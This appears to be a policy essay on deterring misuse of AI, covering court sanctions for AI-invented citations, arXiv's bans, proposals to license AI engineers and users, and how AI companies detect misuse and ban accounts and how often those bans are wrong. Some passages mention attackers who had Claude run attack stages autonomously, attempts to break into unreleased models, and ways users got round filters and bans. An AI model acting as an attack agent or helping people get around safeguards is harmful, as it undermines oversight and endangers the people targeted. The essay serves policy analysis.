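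The table also suggests that deterrence weakens as models improve. A lawyer whose tool gets one citation in 80 wrong will usually get away with not checking, and will conclude that checking is unnecessary.

The chance that somebody notices misuse is a guess, but it is certainly below 100%. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. The problem came to light on appeal, and the appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500.

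### What evidence would settle it

The most useful number would be the share of all filings that contain an invented citation, whether or not anyone noticed. Nobody seems to have published this rate for any court. Researchers could estimate it by drawing a random sample of briefs from before and after a well-known sanction and looking up every case cited. Liu and colleagues' work makes this feasible, because their best automated checker reliably recognised cases that do not exist. The checker was less dependable overall, and had particular trouble with wrong page numbers and with real cases that do not support the point. It caught 84% of all planted errors, but its combined accuracy score of 55% implies that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false.

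People who represent themselves make a natural comparison group. They use the same chatbots and appear before the same judges, who can fine them, but they have no licence to lose. If invented citations fell faster among lawyers than among the self-represented after a wave of suspensions, that would be decent evidence that the suspensions worked. If both fell together, better models would be the likelier explanation. The database records the date and the type of party, so anyone could make a rough comparison now. Vaquill's yearly breakdown covers only lawyers, and Charlotin's quarterly figures combine all parties.

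Oregon's schedule of penalties applies only in that state, so a study could also compare briefs there with briefs in neighbouring states over the same months.

There is only anecdotal evidence on repeat offenders. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which one side filed over half of its invented citations after it knew about the problem. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports that a UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer in September 2026 for repeatedly failing to verify AI-assisted submissions. Compliance Hub mentions a New Jersey lawyer whom courts sanctioned twice. Only the New Jersey case clearly involves someone who offended again after a penalty. Calculating a rate of repeat offending would require looking up the lawyer in each of the 587 decisions and following them for a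 few years.

Courts may adopt new rules before that question is answered. California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed treating a lawyer's signature on a filing as a statement that its citations are genuine, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). These rules would make violations easier to prove. Automatically checking citations when a lawyer uploads a brief would probably do more, because it would work like Nagin's sentinel, stopping false citations before they reached a judge.

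### Researchers

Scientists face the same temptation with their reference lists, but much less scrutiny. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, including arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. By a conservative estimate, papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references that an AI had made up. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The closest legal equivalent is a list of about 2,300 decisions over more than three years. The comparison is crude, since one figure counts references and the other counts cases. But a scientific paper, unlike a court filing, has no opponent with a reason to look up its sources.

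In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers with clear signs of unchecked AI output. The Next Web called this the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the standard of proof is "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. He said software flags suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses.

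After the one-year ban, the author can ask to return. In some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference. This restriction usually ends after three such papers, so the full penalty can last well beyond a year.

All co-authors who agreed to be on the paper normally share the responsibility. This is probably the strongest part of the policy, because it gives several people a reason to read the references. arXiv makes an exception for teams of thousands, letting the collaboration find and punish the person responsible. Yin found that invented references were especially common among small and early-career teams, which have fewer people to catch a mistake. A year away from arXiv may also hurt those researchers most, since they are still trying to get their work noticed.

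It is unclear how likely offenders are to be banned, and Sigurðsson did not say how many authors have been suspended so far. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) quotes research integrity experts who support the rule but doubt anyone can police it at this scale. Sigurðsson himself says detection tools go out of date quickly as models change and users adapt. Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects innocent authors, but it also leaves anyone who deletes the obvious traces fairly safe from a ban.

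A ban from arXiv does not end a scientific career either. The author can still submit papers to journals and conferences, and may even have to do so to return to arXiv. Journals and conferences can also punish misuse by rejecting a paper, retracting it after publication or refusing the author's later submissions. But the reviewers who would have to discover the misuse are mostly unpaid volunteers, and Yin's results suggest that they often miss it.

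### Carelessness and deliberate harm

Nearly all of these sanctions are for failing to check something. The rules differ on when carelessness can be punished, even among American federal courts. In New York's federal appeals circuit, a judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. This rule protected David Schwartz, a lawyer for Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen. Schwartz filed three invented cases that Cohen had given him, but he believed another lawyer had found them. The judge saw at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction. Rodriguez wants an objective test everywhere, under which lawyers who did not make reasonable checks would be at fault whatever they believed.

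Carelessness is in some ways a good target for sanctions, because careless lawyers and scientists work under their own names, have careers to lose and can avoid the penalty with an hour's effort. Any deliberate misconduct usually came later, when the lawyer lied to a judge who already had the false citations.

Someone who sets out to misuse a model will avoid leaving such evidence. A lawyer who used AI to forge a client's signature or write investment scams could be struck off for the fraud, but the disciplinary body might never learn that AI was involved. The record on invented citations is therefore weak evidence about whether discipline deters deliberate misuse.

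A police case from England comes closer to deliberate misuse, although policing is not a licensed profession in the sense used here. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes an officer investigating a serious assault who uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim's statement that would bring "the highest sentence" and make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it left the attacker's four-year sentence in place. The officer lost their frontline role but, from this account, appears to have kept their job.

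## Whether people who build or use AI should need a licence

The lawyers who filed invented citations had licences that could be revoked, but most people who write software, run AI products or misuse a chatbot have no such licence. Several proposals would change this by licensing the engineers who build AI systems, or by requiring users to qualify for access to the riskiest capabilities.

### The proposals

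The most detailed proposal is in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, where Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, argues that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board of engineers and members of the public would decide which tasks count as AI engineering, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who break them. Penalties would range from fines and extra training to revoking the licence. Academic research and open-source work would not require a licence, because Sharma thinks the people doing it are not building systems for the public to use.

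Sharma's main concern is bad engineering. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course, some of them within four weeks. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 and found none fit for clinical use. The threat of losing a licence could discourage such carelessness, and licensed engineers might build models that are harder to misuse. But licensing engineers would not deter a customer from using a well-built model for fraud.

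Voluntary certification is a milder option. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, says in *Delivering on the AI Opportunities Action Plan* that it is adding an AI option to its Chartered IT Professional standard. BCS can discipline members who break its code, but its president, Alastair Revell, conceded in UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* that "we can't stop people from practising". He wants the government to make chartered status a licence to practise in areas such as AI.

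BCS's *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK* reports that 82% of over 2,000 adults surveyed wanted professional registration for people in high-impact AI roles, though BCS commissioned the survey and would gain members from such a rule. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, is sceptical of voluntary codes, partly because losing a society membership is a weak penalty. Hadley also cites an experiment in which reading a professional code did not change how students and software professionals responded to 11 ethical problems.

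Other proposals deal with users. *The AI Driver's Licence*, written when GPT-4o was a leading model, would require people to earn a licence through technical and ethical training before using any AI system that EU law classes as high-risk. Newer proposals would limit particular capabilities to approved people rather than require a public licence. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level, but users of higher-risk tools would have to show that they are legitimate.

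*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests that AI companies should let only authorised security researchers ask a model for working demonstrations of how to exploit a software flaw. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving verified virologists access to capabilities that could also help a terrorist, and revoking the access of anyone who tries to get around the safeguards.

### What the argument assumes

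The threat of revocation prevents misuse only to the extent that five things are true:

1. The people who misuse AI hold the credential.
2. They cannot do the work without it.
3. Somebody detects the misuse and traces it to them.
4. The disciplinary body acts.
5. They lose more than they gain from the misuse.

### Who would hold the licence

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and political activists. One Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. If its members work for the Russian state, as Anthropic suspects, their employer wants them to spy, and a Western licensing board could not threaten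 their careers.

Some of the others did have careers to protect. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates at a school of computing and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. That student might well have worried about losing a licence to work in computer security, but only a Chinese authority could have threatened to take it away. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles. Its staff needed no licence to sell advertising.

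Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a fair sample of misuse. Ordinary misusers probably include more people who have jobs they could lose. But they could work in any occupation, so a licensing scheme that covered them all would have to license the general public.

### The failed attempt to license software engineers

Software engineering in the United States shows how hard it is to make a new licence mandatory. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Its licensing board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help design an exam. Communications of the ACM, the ACM's magazine, reports that the ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as "premature" and unlikely to solve software quality problems. In June 2000, the ACM left its joint committee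 with the IEEE Computer Society, believing the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

The ACM objected partly because a software engineer could get a licence only by qualifying as a Professional Engineer, which meant passing an exam that covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The ACM also feared that the public would treat the licence as a guarantee of reliable software, which the field did not yet know how to provide.

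In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the chairs of an ACM task force described a more basic problem, which was that nearly every state exempted engineers from licensing if they worked for a company or the federal government. Licensing mainly affected people who sold engineering services to the public or signed designs that needed state approval. Almost everyone who wrote software for systems where errors could kill would therefore have been exempt. In 2001, about 40% of civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers.

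The exam became national in 2013 and attracted 81 candidates in five sittings. NCEES, the council that runs US engineering licence exams, discontinued it after April 2019. Hadley blames low interest outside Texas, broad exemptions even within the state, and weak enforcement, and sees this history as a bad sign for licensing AI developers.

Hardly anyone needed the licence that was on offer, so this history doesn't show that a compulsory one would fail. Sharma's scheme would close the largest gap by covering engineers who build commercial products for a company, but it would still leave out open-source developers.

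AI has also made it easier to do without engineers, so licensing programmers does little to stop people who no longer need to know how to program. Anthropic describes a lone activist who used Claude to build a searchable database of tens of millions of rows of personal data to expose political opponents. It also found data thieves who often did not understand the systems they were breaking into and left the details to the model.

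A user licence could effectively limit who uses a model that stays on its developer's servers, but not who uses an open-weight one. Carter and Butchello warn that releasing only the code and training data would still let a skilled user with enough computing power build an equivalent model.

### Tracing misuse to the right person

Requiring a licence number on every request would not always make misuse easy to trace, because if someone used a stolen API key, the first suspect would be an innocent licence holder. The activist in Anthropic's report used only stolen keys for a month, which mixed the activist's requests with those of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks.

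Investigators can use evidence from outside the account to identify who is behind it. Anthropic connected the fake news sites to a single operator because they shared web infrastructure, and traced the operation to LKM Company. But this takes specialist staff, and few companies would do it for an ordinary scam.

Disciplining engineers is difficult because many people work on the same product. Sharma borrows a solution from construction. In 1981, a walkway collapsed at a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. One engineer argued that others had been responsible for the faulty part, but the American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee decided that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gave final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from its training data to its safety tests. This makes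 it clear whom to discipline, but it could let a company pass the blame to an employee who had little control over the product.

### Getting the board to act

Medical boards' record gives little reason to expect a new AI licensing board to punish misconduct often. Sharma accepts that medical boards lack staff and money, and proposes generous funding, more members from outside the profession, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. More money would probably help, since better-staffed medical boards discipline more doctors.

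The board would also need rules it could enforce. Sharma points to psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing. AI standards that took that long would be obsolete before they took effect. The ACM chairs thought the usual three-year cycle for updating exams was already too slow for software. But in an earlier article, *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) argues that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. A rule against secretly disabling a model's safeguards, for example, probably wouldn't take six years to write.

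### Whether the loss would be large enough

Sharma argues that engineers would be very cautious because breaking the standards would mean "gambling with your own livelihood". This is plausible for a well-paid engineer, even if revocation is rare. Suppose 30% of misuse is discovered and the board revokes the licence in 20% of those cases. The chance of losing the licence is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If the licence is worth $3 million in future earnings, the expected loss is $180,000.

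The risk of losing a licence is enough to deter an engineer from skipping a safety test to meet a deadline. It would not deter crime on the scale Anthropic describes, where one hacker sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from a single break-in. At a 6% chance of revocation, a licence would have to be worth $25 million to outweigh even the smaller sum.

### Where a licence would help most

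The argument works best for people inside AI companies. They work under their own names, often earn a lot, and use systems that their employer can monitor. They may also already have access to things that outsiders can't reach, such as unreleased models. The hacker who wanted millions for stolen data also tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model, and every one failed.

An AI company can dismiss a dishonest engineer without a licensing scheme, but the engineer may then join a competitor, as financial advisers with misconduct records found jobs at new firms. Revoking a licence would prevent that, at least within the same country. A licence could also protect engineers who refuse to do something dangerous. Sharma compares these engineers to doctors, whom a hospital cannot order to see twice as many patients if that would endanger patient care.

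Laboratory scientists often need no licence, but they depend on an institution for equipment, money and colleagues. Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) propose that research institutions vet their own scientists and vouch for them before they use biological AI tools. The system would also screen the tools' output and watch for behaviour that does not fit the declared research. The proposal would require no new law, and a scientist who lost an institution's backing would lose much more than an AI account. But it could shut out capable researchers without an institution's backing. Carter and Butchello want the criteria to accommodate legitimate users in varied circumstances.

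Doctors, nurses, lawyers and others who already need a licence are the easiest group to cover, because nobody has to create a new credential. A nurse who uses a chatbot to falsify patient records can lose the right to practise under ordinary rules against dishonesty.

Governments could also require a credential for work they pay for. Hadley cites the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's suggestion to focus licensing or certification on developers of high-risk or public-sector tools, such as facial recognition for the police. BCS recommends registration for all technology roles in the public sector, including contractors' roles. Such a requirement seems more workable than licensing the whole industry, because a government can refuse to hire or pay anyone who isn't registered.

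### Barriers to entry and higher prices

Licensing keeps some people out of an occupation and lets the rest charge more. Sharma concedes that some requirements are hard to defend, such as American cosmetologists needing on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But Sharma points out that even harsh critics of licensing accept it where customers cannot judge the quality of a service, and thinks AI clearly qualifies. To stop engineers from protecting their own incomes, at least half the licensing board could be people who do not practise, and the government could enforce competition law against it. Sharma also expects a portable licence to help engineers leave large companies and start their own.

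The ACM chairs thought the industry would not accept a hard licensing exam, because it would exclude many people whom employers badly needed, and that an easy exam would do little for safety. Many competent software engineers also have no computer science degree. A licence could expose engineers to malpractice suits, and insurance against these cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions. Sharma expects employers to pay for the insurance, but a small start-up might struggle to. These costs would fall on honest engineers but not on a scammer with a stolen API key, which is a good reason to keep any licensing requirement narrow.

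### What a licence certifies when AI does the work

Clients normally take a licence as evidence that its holder has expert judgement most people lack. Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost. The law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe a drug and a licensed engineer to sign off a bridge, even if AI produced much of the reasoning. Clients still pay prices that depend on how few people hold the licence, although the work has become far cheaper.

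Lovén suggests several replacements. A narrower credential could cover one way of working with AI, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Auditors could certify the working process instead of the person. Or professionals could be strictly liable for errors in any AI output they sign, even if they had taken care.

Strict liability fits best with revocation, because the licence holder is responsible for the work whether a person or a model produced it. Strict liability is harsher than the objective test that Rodriguez wants for lawyers, which excuses those who made reasonable checks. A careful doctor could lose their career over a model's mistake that no reasonable check would have caught. A board could avoid this by making professionals pay for such errors but revoking licences only when they sign work without checking it.

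## How AI companies close accounts, and how often they are wrong

AI companies already exclude far more people than any licensing board does. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At that rate, it bans more accounts in half an hour than US medical boards took serious actions in all of 2023. Nobody could hold a hearing for each ban, so the companies rely on software to find violations and on appeals to correct many of the mistakes.

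### From a flag to a closed account

AI companies search for violations themselves, whereas medical boards mostly wait for complaints. OpenAI's content moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), lists several kinds of software for this. Classifiers sort text or images into categories, such as "fraud" or "harmless". Hash-matching turns an uploaded file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal files. OpenAI also uses blocklists and reasoning models, and follows up on reports from users and outsiders.

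Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. It can run several during a conversation, each designed to detect a particular kind of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Google's software scans requests to the Gemini API, and Google keeps the prompts and answers for 55 days to look for violations.

A person may then check what the software found. When OpenAI's systems flag a conversation that may involve violence, trained staff read it in context and look at the user's earlier behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They have to distinguish someone planning an attack from a novelist or a worried reader of the news. For other violations, OpenAI says only that a person may review the case. Google's employees may confirm or correct the software's classification and manually review a project that keeps looking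 suspicious.

OpenAI sends warnings for disallowed content, attempts to get around its safety filters, spam, phishing, misuse of API keys and abnormal use. The account stays open at this point, according to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* If the violations continue, OpenAI may restrict the account or close it permanently. The penalty depends on factors such as the law, how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before.

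OpenAI makes an exception for violence, where it aims to revoke access as soon as reviewers decide that a user's offence warrants a ban. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Some people lose access without having misused anything. OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account if someone else seems to have broken into it, and may deactivate an account if its owner does not complete a required identity or age check.

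Anthropic and Google take similar steps before closing an account. On its most capable models, Anthropic now also blocks some requests outright, such as requests to create ransomware or steal large amounts of data.

All three companies accept appeals. OpenAI and Google include an appeal link in the ban notice, and OpenAI also has a web form for people who cannot open the emailed notice. Users appeal in writing, and the company that imposed the ban decides the appeal.

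### When one person in an organisation offends

A whole firm can lose access because of one employee. In the Hacker News forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a firm that apparently works in agriculture complains that Anthropic closed its entire Team plan without notice. The firm did not know whether conversations about fertiliser, GPS satellites or something else had led to the ban. It had tried several ways of contacting Anthropic and received no answer.

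The firm also had a separate API account with the same administrators. After the ban, its keys still worked and Anthropic sent a renewal bill. But the administrators could not see the firm's usage or billing, because Anthropic had blocked their email addresses. This is only the firm's side of the story. If it is accurate, the ban punished honest employees but would not have stopped a dangerous user who had a key.

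One argument for holding organisations responsible is that an employer that could lose its access has a reason to supervise its staff, much as arXiv's rule gives co-authors a reason to read each other's references. That only works if the employer knows what to supervise. As the firm points out, collective bans also let a disgruntled employee or a careless intern cut off everyone else.

### How many accounts Anthropic closes

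Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The table combines totals from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub, with rates calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
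| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but the number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Appeals therefore succeeded more than three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at recognising them.

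These totals do not measure dangerous misuse alone, because they also include people who broke Anthropic's consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on where Claude is available. Someone in China who used Claude for homework counts the same as someone who used it to write ransomware. Under the version of the regional rules in force since 12 November 2026, a company based in a supported region is also ineligible if its controlling owners are in an unsupported one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

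Anthropic separately counts the reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation that it sends to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. It sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026, about one for every 760 bans. More than four in five came from hash-matching, which recognises images that investigators already know about.

### Why bans jumped in 2026

Anthropic has not explained the jump in its published figures. A broader definition is unlikely to be the main reason. The two 2025 editions mention only usage policy violations, while the January 2026 edition adds violations of the terms of service and regional rules. But that edition covers the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned only 1.45 million accounts.

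A crackdown on users in China may have contributed. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes stronger detection after reports that companies including ByteDance and Ant Group had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Anthropic was closing accounts worldwide that broke its rules. But Chang's article appeared in July, so it is weak evidence about what happened in January.

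The best-known campaign was far too small to explain the total number of bans. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. That is about 0.2% of the number of accounts Anthropic banned in those six months.

Growth probably explains part of the rise. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than eight times its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts because much of it can come from a few large customers. Mass-produced fake accounts could also explain some of the rise. 袁 mentions a new account that Anthropic closed within a minute, which suggests that the company judges some accounts by how people open them, before anyone has used them much.

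Anthropic is hard to compare with its competitors because OpenAI's moderation page and Google's API guidelines describe how the companies enforce their rules but give no totals. When many ChatGPT users reported losing their accounts in early November 2026, OpenAI did not announce how many it had closed, according to 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Nobody knows how many misusers AI companies miss, so even a complete count of closed accounts would not show how likely a misuser is to lose access. Some keep access long enough to spend a lot of money. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Anthropic told investors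 that stricter enforcement may affect its growth, so it has a financial reason to be slow with its biggest offenders, whereas a medical board that revokes a licence loses only a renewal fee.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a small group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The study included only those with enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

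Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 accounts it studied (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware. These were well-documented cyber cases, so the share cannot be applied to banned accounts in general. In 2025 alone, Anthropic banned about 2,600 accounts for every one in the study. The share may not hold for all cyber bans either, because an account closed after one suspicious request leaves little evidence to match to a catalogue.

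Many of these users had received a lot of help before losing access. The median account used 16 techniques, and 80% used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 54 accounts used AI to move through a network after breaking in, the behavior that Guru and colleagues found to be the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A change in which cases had enough detail could also have raised the share.

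The most dangerous users can look ordinary. An espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out many stages of an attack with little human help. A detection system that looked only at individual requests to catch such groups would probably also flag many security professionals doing their jobs.

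### Why accurate software can ban mostly innocent people

Suppose a company has one million accounts, and 0.1% of them belong to misusers. Its software detects 99% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The company bans every account the software flags.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company has one million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to misusers. Its software correctly bans 990 of those and wrongly bans 0.5% of the 999,000 innocent accounts, or 4,995. About five out of six bans are wrong, even though the software judges about 99.5% of all accounts correctly.

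To put this generally, let m be the share of accounts that belong to misusers, s the share of misusers the software detects, and f the share of innocent users it flags. The share of bans that are correct is then

m × s / (m × s + (1 − m) × f)

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. In the table, the software stays the same and only the number of misusers changes.

| Misusers per million accounts | Correct bans | Wrong bans | Share of bans that are correct |
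|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 4,500 | 96% |

Fake sign-ups may be so common that nearly all bans for them are correct. People planning attacks are so rare that equally accurate software would mostly flag innocent users. If 1,000 in every million accounts belonged to misusers, for example, 90% of bans would be correct only if the software flagged no more than about one innocent user in 9,000. If a company combines its bans for fake sign-ups and attack planning, a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for the most serious accusations.

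Heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the software checks each conversation separately and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Someone who has 500 conversations a year then has a roughly 5% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of at least one false flag. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is too simple, because a toxicologist or a security researcher will set off the same classifier repeatedly.

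Human review can make bans much more accurate. If reviewers in the first example confirmed 95% of the correct flags and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, the company would ban about 941 misusers and 500 innocent people. The share of correct bans would rise from 17% to 65%, though reviewers would wrongly clear about 50 misusers. But a five-minute review of each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would have taken 950,000 hours, or about 1,000 people working full time for six months.

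Wrong bans also weaken deterrence, though only slightly at these rates. Under Becker's condition, deterrence depends on how much breaking the rules adds to the risk of a ban. In the example, the risk is 99% for misusers and 0.5% for everyone else, so people still have good reason to obey. They would have much less reason if they thought bans were random. The agricultural firm had started to think this way and complained that every move was dangerous because it could not tell what had caused the ban.

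### Why overturned appeals do not measure wrongful bans

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, which is 0.4% of all bans and 10.6% of those appealed. If all bans were as likely to be wrong as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been wrongful. The true number could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or even outside that range.

An innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a scammer with hundreds of accounts, so the error rate among people who didn't appeal is probably lower than 10.6%. But many innocent users may never appeal, because they miss the email or find it easier to switch to a competitor.

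Some successful appeals may come from people who did break the rules. 袁 describes a template that a member of the Chinese forum LINUX DO posted in August 2024 for writing to Anthropic in English and explaining away unusual logins. Claude was never officially available in mainland China, but if a user there got an account back this way, the ban would be counted as a mistake that had been corrected.

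What counts as a mistake can also be unclear. Another user in 袁's history had used Claude from mainland China for more than a year when Anthropic closed the account, saying its owner was under 18. The user, apparently an adult, was baffled by that reason but would have accepted a ban for being in China. The stated reason was probably wrong, but Anthropic's regional rules would have justified the same ban.

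Companies can also be wrong to reject an appeal. In November 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber reported losing an account over a supposed link to another closed account. The subscriber denied ever having had a second account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without knowing what OpenAI checked.

Companies sometimes correct mistakes without an appeal. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI restored access for a group of users it had "incorrectly suspended", in an incident lasting under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). A count of successful appeals would not include these users.

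One user, Madbaron (2026), claims in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that appealing made things worse. Madbaron reports appealing at once, receiving an automatic refusal, and then seeing OpenAI restore the accounts of people who had waited. A member of OpenAI's staff replied that specialists had reviewed this ban by hand and that it had come a day before the mass suspension (which the staff member dated to 5 July, probably by mistake). They give conflicting versions but agree that OpenAI's support staff could not reopen a final decision.

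An AI company could measure its error rate by taking a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and asking reviewers who did not know the original decision to judge them again. If it published the results separately for fraud, cyber misuse and regional violations, users could see which accusations are least reliable.

### A user's rights and a licensee's

An American doctor who may lose a licence has a legal right to notice and a hearing, but an AI user's rights come mainly from a contract that the company wrote. OpenAI may tell users the details of a penalty and the reasons for it, but does not promise to. *OpenAI Usage Policies*, a page on the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, quotes a clause in which OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. The clause also lets users appeal.

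Some of this difference is reasonable. A doctor without a licence cannot legally work, but someone who loses a ChatGPT account can use Claude or Gemini the same afternoon. That argument is much weaker for a firm whose product depends on one company's model, and weaker for people who kept irreplaceable material in their accounts. Some users who complained about OpenAI in November had lost access to notes and diaries. Letting banned users download their own data, as Anthropic does within limits, takes little work and hardly helps a misuser.

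EU law gives users more protection, but only for some services. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a company that stores users' content to give clear and specific reasons if it closes an account because of illegal content or content that breaks its terms. Under Article 20, online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must give users at least six months to complain free of charge and cannot leave decisions on complaints to software alone. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the company.

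Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to be covered by the Act. Its latest report on moderation, enforcement and complaints for those features covers May to December 2025. Features that publish users' material, such as shared chats, are the most likely to qualify as a platform. A private conversation with a chatbot is not shared with other users, so a European whom Anthropic bans for a private request may have few of these rights.

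OpenAI has separate appeal routes for users in the UK, Australia and Brazil when an action falls under their national rules.

### Speed and secrecy

In November 2026, users complained mostly that their ChatGPT accounts had stopped working without a warning or an email. Some of these accounts cost $200 a month. One user had joined OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme and protected the account with a physical security key. This user suspected that connecting through servers in different countries had caused the ban, but did not know. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not discuss individual accounts in public and directed users to the appeal form.

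Other users looked for patterns in OpenAI's bans. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists the groups that seemed to be hit hardest, including people who resold API credit, shared subscriptions, or bought them through countries where ChatGPT is cheaper. Some people who had apparently done none of this also lost their accounts. The article speculates that OpenAI was removing violators before its new usage policies took effect on 20 November, but OpenAI had made no statement. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign, wants companies to give banned users a real reason, a real review and a way to regain access.

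Companies have a strong reason to close accounts quickly when someone may get hurt. OpenAI points out that violent intent can quickly turn into action. A process like a medical board's would be too slow to prevent the harm.

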